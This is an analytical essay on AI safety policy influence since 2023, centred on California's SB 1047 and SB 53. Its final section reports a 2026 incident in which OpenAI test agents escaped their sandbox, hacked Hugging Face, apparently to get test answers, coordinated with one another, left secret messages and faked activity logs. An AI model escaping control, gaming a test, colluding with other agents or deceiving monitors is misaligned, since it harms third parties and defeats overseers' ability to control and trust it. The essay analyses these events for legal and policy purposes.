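# Evidence that AI safety influence grew rather than shrank after 2023

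## The forecast of shrinking influence and how to test it

The AI safety community is the loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups, funders and officials whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its operators can no longer control. For years, few people outside the community paid attention to the subject, until heads of government took it up in 2023. Developments since then include state legislation in California, New York and Illinois, a European code of practice, government bodies that test AI models, and safety rules that the largest developers wrote for themselves. People who follow the field disagree on whether the community's influence grew or shrank over this period, partly because they count different things as influence.

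They also disagree on who belongs to the AI safety community. Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, noted in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shares many of the community's worries and also lobbies as a business with a product to sell. The community is far more powerful if such companies count as members.

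### A forecast of decline

By the middle of 2023, some members of the community had begun to warn that its influence might be at its peak. They reasoned that when a small group has worked for years on a problem nobody powerful cares about, officials who start to care find few other people to ask, so the group gains far more influence than its size would suggest. But the same attention brings in governments with budgets, famous professors, journalists, and companies with money at stake, many of whom officials already know and trust. The group's influence then shrinks, possibly fast. They concluded that advocates should use their head start at once and help the new arrivals begin well, since a newcomer's first commitments tend to shape later ones.

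Taken literally, the forecast is about relative influence. An advocate who was one of three people briefing a minister in 2022 and one of three hundred in 2025 has lost most of her share of the minister's attention, but more of her proposals may become law. The forecast implies failure only if we also assume that the newcomers want different things and get them.

Ngo gave reasons to expect that. He called the community "structurally power-seeking" because, whatever their motives, its members raise a lot of money, seek influence inside governments and companies, favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, and try to keep research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from general release. Outsiders cannot easily tell this from self-interest, so they push back. His examples of the backlash included criticism of billionaire philanthropy, press campaigns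 with a conspiratorial angle and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. He also expected people who are very good at winning power struggles to join in as control over AI came to look like a serious form of power.

In the same essay, Ngo gave a reason to expect the opposite, writing that more people will become worried enough to join the coalition as AI systems grow more capable. A reader who later reviewed the essay on the same page thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it would be to keep the issue out of party politics. The reader argued that prominent issues in the United States become partisan by default, so advocates have to trade off public attention against cross-party agreement.

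### The community's position in 2023

If AI safety influence peaked in 2023, the peak lasted about eight months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind current AI.

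President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October. Two days later, the first AI Safety Summit, initiated by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, began at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the European Union all signed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable models.

Then, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had a duty to a non-profit mission, and two of its members had close ties to the safety community. It cited Altman's lack of candour, not a dispute over safety. Within five days staff and investors had forced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board. Many observers concluded that a safety-minded board could not prevail against a company's investors and staff, whatever its formal powers.

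### The evidence for decline

Press coverage in 2024 took that conclusion further. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted against Altman, left the company in May. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described him as the last influential leader there known to question the push to deploy AI fast. Axios wrote that Altman's belief in quick and wide release had become "the consensus reality of Silicon Valley". This evidence is about companies and bears less directly on governments, where the community had made its clearest gains.

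The mood in Congress was also changing. IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were arguing that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would hand the American lead to China. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had called in 2023 for regulation of the most advanced models, said in 2024 that he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, rejected licensing outright. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of the year, said that the movement had gone from the fringe to the mainstream in 2023, influenced both Congress and the European Union, and then provoked a backlash by going too far. Critics have some incentive to exaggerate the power of the people they criticise, but the review's timeline matched the one given by the community's own members.

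Lobbying records show that many others had begun lobbying on AI. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, over 190 per cent more than in 2022, as reported in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyists in 2023, up from 1,552 a year earlier. The 3,410 figure counts a person once for every client and represents 2,136 individuals.

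These counts overstate the opposition. Technology companies accounted for close to 700 of the 3,410, or about a fifth, as Public Citizen also found, and the rest worked for finance, health care, telecommunications and other industries with their own reasons to care about AI law. Growth also slowed. A Financial Times analysis, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, found more than 500 organisations lobbying in the first half of 2025, almost double the 2023 figure but about the same as in the first half of 2024. Spending kept rising, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both set new spending highs in the first quarter of 2026.

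The AI safety community also has substantial money of its own, which the picture of a small group swamped by rich newcomers tends to leave out. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that one team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave away over $150 million in 2025 to build up the field. This sum is not directly comparable to the lobbying figure, because lobbying disclosures cover a narrow legal category, while capacity-building money pays largely for finding and training people. Neither includes campaign spending, for which industry-backed groups had amassed hundreds of millions of dollars by early 2026, according to Sludge (2026).

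### Lasting decline or a low point

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives the most detailed account of how safety advocates lost their early influence. In 2023, he argues, politicians knew that they knew little about AI and wanted an expert to explain it. Safety advocates could do that and attach their policies to the explanation. His main example is Sunak, whose repeated meetings with advocates led to the Bletchley summit and Britain's AI safety institute. By his account, politicians later came to believe that they understood AI and learned which side each expert was on, so advice that had once seemed neutral now looked like advocacy.

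Leicht found little of the political leverage that advocacy needs. Voters support safety rules in polls but do not rank AI safety among the issues they care about. The subject was associated closely enough with the Democrats to attract Republican retaliation, but the Democrats had no plans to make it a priority. The proposals also had too many downsides, above all political ones, to pass quietly with votes from both parties.

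Leicht's claim that the demand for explanation has faded fits poorly with the lobbying evidence. Academics told the Associated Press that AI companies' lobbyists gained an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their visits as education, an observation that Sludge repeats. Congress may still have wanted explanation in 2024 and simply had more people offering it. That would support the original forecast better than it supports Leicht's account of it.

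Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reads the same events as a fluctuation. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she writes that political interest has "waxed and waned dramatically". Britain hosted a safety summit in November 2023, but the later summit in Paris was called an "action" summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. She attributes much of this change to new governments and competing priorities, and thinks an incident or a startling new capability could reverse it. She advises advocates to have proposals ready for that moment and, until then, to pursue measures that also serve other government aims, such as preparing for a crisis.

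If Leicht is right, advocates who carry on as before should win less and less, and their wins should hurt them later. He warned against "poisoned wins", including state laws, because every unpopular provision would give opponents something to use against advocates in the next fight. If Whittlestone is right, weak years are poor evidence of the trend, and proposals that fail in one year may pass in another with few changes. A single law in 2025 or 2026 is not enough to show which account is right, but a series of cases might be, provided that each is judged against the same list of what advocates originally wanted.

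### What advocates were asking for

No single organisation speaks for the community, so the list has to come from several documents from 2023 and early 2024. The pause letter of March 2023 asked for more than a pause. In May 2023 Altman, whose membership of the community is doubtful at best, asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency. In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and other scientists published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper with the most complete set of demands. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored.

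| Demand | What it meant | Dated source |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Regulators get access to advanced models before deployment and check them for dangerous capabilities | Bengio, Hinton and others, October 2023 |
| Outside audits | Independent experts check that developers follow shared safety protocols | Pause letter, March 2023 |
| Incident reporting | Developers report dangerous events to the authorities | Bengio, Hinton and others, October 2023 |
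| Ability to shut a model down | Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 |
| Liability | Developers answer in law for harm that their models cause | Pause letter, March 2023 |
| Licensing | Developers need official permission above some level of capability | Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 |
| Protection of model weights | Security strong enough to keep out hackers who work for a state | Bengio, Hinton and others, October 2023 |

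The demands differ a good deal in how much they burden companies. Incident reporting requires a company only to fill in a form honestly, whereas licensing gives an official the power to stop a product. Two laws that each adopt one item from the table may therefore represent very different amounts of influence. The table also omits the largest request, the pause. No leading laboratory stopped training for six months in 2023, and no government ordered one to.

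### Five questions for each case

In the American state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that develops such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have the heaviest duties under the laws. California and New York define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows that framework. A critical safety incident is an event that the developer is legally required to report to the state. A safety institute is a government body that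 tests advanced models, whatever its current name.

The main threat to the state measures is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under a milder form, called floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum standard and stricter state laws remain in force.

With these terms in place, the same questions apply to a statute, a code, an institute or a company's promise:

1. What did advocates or their allies first propose?
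2. How much of it survived into the final text?
3. Whom does the result bind, and with what penalty?
4. What did developers or officials do differently because of it?
5. Which attempts to remove it has it withstood?

The second question measures dilution, the loss or weakening of provisions between proposal and final text. The last three questions together define durable influence. A measure has it if it binds someone, changes conduct and survives a serious attempt to remove it. A law that nobody has tried to remove has not yet met the third condition, and it may have survived because it requires so little.

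Access to officials is not one of the five. Meetings, summit invitations and advisory posts are easy to count, and the community had plenty of them in 2023, but they matter here only through what officials did as a result. Sunak's meetings with advocates led to an institute, while other meetings produce only publicity. An advocate with no access to the governor's office can still see a proposal pass because voters, courts or a frightening incident pushed it through. In that case the outcome is real but the advocate contributed little to it, whether or not the law works.

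Biden's executive order shows why all five questions are necessary. It was a success judged by access and by its text. Developers whose training runs exceeded 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about those runs, the results of their safety tests and their protection of model weights. But much had already been dropped, since the order contained no licensing scheme and no new liability. The order did bind companies, but the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for regular reporting only in September 2024 and never completed them, so any effect on conduct had little time to appear. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It therefore fails the test of durable influence, though the state laws still use its threshold of 10^26 operations.

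### Why failed bills count

A survey of enacted laws would make the community look more successful than it is, because it would leave out the bills that failed. If one group of advocates got one of its two bills enacted and another got one of ten, the survey would count one law for each, and the groups would look equally successful. The survey would also miss much of the dilution, since bills often pass because the sponsor has already removed what opponents minded most.

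A year without legislation can also be a victory for the AI industry. The lawmakers and lobbyists cited by ABC News judged the industry's campaign in Congress successful because no bill to regulate AI was moving. Such a victory leaves no text to analyse and shows up only in a list of failed bills, the best known of which is SB 1047, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. Organisations also shut down. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts, includes a September 2025 notice that the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had closed.

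Defeats are hard to count because a failed bill may supply the wording for a later one that passes. Scoring the failure as zero would miss that contribution, while scoring the later law as a new success would hide how much its drafters gave up. The sounder method is to follow each proposal from its first draft through defeat, revision and any later enactment, and compare the final result with the demands of 2023. Even this method will miss some influence, because officials who help draft an order or soften a bill seldom say publicly who persuaded them.

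## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models in two years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Senator Scott Wiener introduced both, and both start from a threshold of 10^26 training operations, so comparing the final texts shows fairly precisely what safety advocates gave up to get a law. SB 1047 would have set a legal standard for how safe a model had to be. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish their own standards, follow them and report serious failures.

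### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of over $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027.

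The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that committed serious crimes with little human supervision. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

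Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of following it, and publish a redacted version. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant halting training and every copy of the model under its control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that critics called this "kill switch" technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The final text partly addressed their objections, because the shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves.

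The central obligation was to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard familiar from negligence law. Before release, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol and whether staff had followed it. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a developer whose safety work fell behind its competitors' would have had a weaker defence.

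From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request. A senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance each year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. A theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls or a model acting on its own initiative would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

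The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court for damages or an order to stop. The large civil penalties applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million.

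### The August amendments and the veto

SB 1047 was stricter in March 2024, when it would have created a new state body to oversee the development of covered models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists two further rounds of amendments on 19 and 22 August, days before the final votes. In them, Wiener dropped the new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a nine-member board inside an existing agency to approve regulations. He also removed criminal penalties for lying in safety filings and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general seek civil penalties for poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which protects start-ups that build on other companies'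 models, was also added that month.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July. After Wiener made them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he stopped short of endorsing it. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk backed the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks, not individual states. Companies that release model weights objected that the duty of care extended to modified copies of a model, including copies the original developer could no longer control.

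Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quotes his veto message. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. But he accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

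Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, gives that account some support. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, and does not consider whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. His first two objections to SB 1047 therefore apply to it at least as strongly. Vetoing one bill and signing the other is defensible, since a badly targeted disclosure rule does less damage than a badly targeted ban on release. Even so, the burden on companies seems to have mattered more than which models the bills covered.

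### How the working group led to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so safety advocates had some reason to expect an unfavorable report.

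The final report, published in June 2025, gave them more than that. It adopted the principle of "trust but verify", arguing that developers know most about their models and should design their own safety practices, but should disclose those practices and let others check them. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. It recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also emphasised independent evaluation and suggested protecting employees who report a danger in good faith, even when nobody has broken a law.

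Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. On 9 July he added disclosure duties for the largest AI companies, drawing on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that sent incident reports to the attorney general, allowed the attorney general to change by regulation which developers the law covered, and protected contractors as well as employees who reported risks.

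Wiener then narrowed the bill again, in amendments dated 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them six days later and explained that they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments:

- deleted independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
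- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- replaced the attorney general's rule-making power with yearly recommendations to the legislature from the Department of Technology
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- made risk assessments of models in internal use confidential

The committee observed that the audit requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Removing it left a law that relies much more on trust than on verification. According to Broadband Breakfast, Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor. Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, also addressed outside verification.

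A broad coalition supported SB 53. Its sponsors were the youth-led group Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Supporters included Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and parents' groups. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to revise their positions after the September amendments, so the list is better evidence of support for the bill in general than for the cuts.

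### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text that Newsom signed. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It imposes a few basic duties on anyone who trains a frontier model and several more on large frontier developers.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it secures unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from its internal use of models. The law does not prescribe the thresholds or the safeguards. A company must review its framework at least once a year. It may weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

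Whenever a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must briefly describe the model, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A company can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with most new models.

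Risks can also arise before release, when a company's own staff use a model for research or programming. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from public records requests.

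All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
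- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights would probably have required a report at once, because it could raise the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the same theft requires a report only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. The narrower definition drew scrutiny after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

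The whistleblower provisions strongly protect the people they cover. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

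SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Outside testers and auditors are not covered by SB 53's protections either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments on these grounds. "Illusion" is too strong for safety staff, who gained real rights, but it is fair for most other people who might notice something wrong.

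The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no civil penalty under that section. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* instead gives a figure of up to US$10 million for repeated violations, perhaps because an earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum.

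### The two texts compared

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Kept |
| Companies with full duties | Any developer of a model costing over $100 million to train | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Weakened |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for most harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Weakened |
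| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None | Dropped |
| Limit on release | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | None | Dropped |
| Safety plan | In place before training, and detailed enough for outsiders to check | Published description of the company's own approach | Weakened |
| Security of model weights | Reasonable protections required by law | Company describes and follows its own practices | Weakened |
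| Full shutdown | Required before training | None | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, where risk has increased | Within 15 days, mostly where harm has occurred | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
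| Oversight body | Board that approves yearly regulations | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | Weakened |
| Checks on computing customers | Operators of large clusters identify customers able to train covered models | None | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster | State plan for CalCompute | State plan for CalCompute | Kept |
| Report for each model | No public report | Published at or before release | Added |
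| Regular reports on internal use | None | Confidential summaries, by default every three months | Added |
| Incident reports from the public | None | Open to anyone | Added |

SB 1047 contained, in some form, every demand that advocates made in 2023 and early 2024 except licensing, or six of the seven. SB 53 has no audit or shutdown requirement and no liability beyond the fine. It keeps a narrower form of incident reporting and leaves testing and the security of model weights to each company's framework.

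SB 53's additions to SB 1047 are modest but have some value. SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess a model before using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, but only SB 53 gives the state regular updates on such use. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general, not only about the safety plan, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

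SB 1047 had far larger penalties than SB 53, but they generally required harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine when a company fails to follow its own framework or leaves out a required summary. Such a fine may influence everyday decisions more than a much larger one that applies only after a disaster, although $1 million probably has little effect on a company with billions in revenue.

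### A first binding law or existing practice

Newsom called SB 53 "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Ars Technica wrote in its headline on the signing that the law had given Big Tech "exactly what it wanted". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) similarly attributed the weaker provisions to lobbying by technology companies.

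Much of the evidence for the critical reading comes from the law's supporters. California's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors were already doing, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. If so, those companies had to change little to meet the main requirements of SB 53.

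Yet the final law included none of the further changes that the industry's trade groups wanted. According to the same analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, an explicit exemption from responsibility for models that others had substantially modified, and no special whistleblower rules for AI companies. They also thought quarterly summaries unnecessary and a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error. Trade groups oppose many harmless bills, so Wiener went too far when he later argued that such opposition proved the law was "actually doing something".

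A better argument for the law is that companies can drop voluntary practices. Anthropic warned that, without legislation, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer abandon its framework altogether and risks a fine for not following it. But the law also gives developers a perverse incentive to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their commitments. Its only safeguard against this is that they must publicly explain changes to their frameworks.

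The modest approach has also attracted support from outside the safety community. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven other co-authors, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Carnegie assessment is not detached, because co-author Cuéllar had helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports required under SB 53.

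SB 53 meets the first condition of durable influence because it binds the largest developers under threat of a fine. President Trump made an early attempt to remove it in December 2025, before it took effect, by signing an executive order against state AI laws.

### The record since January 2026

There is less evidence that the law changed what companies do. In December 2025, shortly before the deadline, Anthropic published a framework written specifically for SB 53. Other large developers already had frameworks of some kind, and a system card can serve as the transparency report the law requires. So a company may be able to comply with documents it would have published anyway.

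In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made the best-known allegation of non-compliance. It accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as having high cyber capability, without safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or undermining oversight. The group said OpenAI's own framework required these safeguards at that capability level. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

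The accusation is unproven, but a year earlier it would have had little legal force, because OpenAI's framework was then a voluntary policy. The dispute also shows a weakness in SB 53, which lacks SB 1047's proposed requirement that developers state their commitments objectively and in enough detail for a third party to see whether they had kept them. Without that requirement, a company can defend itself by arguing that its own framework was unclear.

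Enforcement depends entirely on the attorney general. Ziosi and her co-authors discuss the law's first year in their November 2026 summary without mentioning a lawsuit or a fine. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, because the report is a guide to implementation and isn't meant to list cases. They treat some basic questions as still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

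Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot compile much of this record. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge whether the law worked. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how often companies used the system without naming them.

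## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of California's law

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI lost control of a group of its own models while testing how well they could hack. They ran as agents, meaning copies of a model that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters and placed the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face without being told to attack another company, apparently to find the answers to the test.

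Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. It recorded more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data, and there were no reports of injuries. Because the damage was limited, OpenAI may have had no duty to tell the state anything.

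### Applying SB 53's definition

On 10 August two committees of the State Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, who oversees homeland security at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He did not explain which parts of the definition the breach failed to meet, according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

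The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury". Another is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The breach caused no deaths or injuries, so neither category covers it. OpenAI had lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, though its witness at the hearing would not say whether the legal term applied. If the loss-of-control category did not require death or injury, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach.

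The law also covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' behaviour fits the definition of such a risk, which includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But the damage is far below the required scale, and a drop in a company's share price does not count towards it.

The remaining category, deception, has four conditions, and an event must meet all of them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared these conditions with the facts known in July and found it unclear whether the breach met them all.

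| Condition in SB 53 | Evidence that the breach met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Deception is hard to define for a machine, and the agents may just have used every available means to finish the task |
| It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | False logs make monitoring harder | The agents escaped through a software flaw, which need not involve deception |
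| This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The test measured hacking skill, not deception | The agents were taking part in a test with reduced safeguards |
| It "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without instructions | The actual damage was very far from mass injury or a $1 billion loss |

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk. On deception, they noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of faked logs, which strengthens the case for a report, came out in late August, after their article and Snow's testimony. The law's exclusion for tests appears only in the deception category and covers only tests meant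 to provoke deception, so KQED was too broad in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Snow was therefore right about three of the four categories, but the fourth is open to argument. His view does not settle the matter, because a court would have to interpret the definition if the attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same uncertainty applies to their laws.

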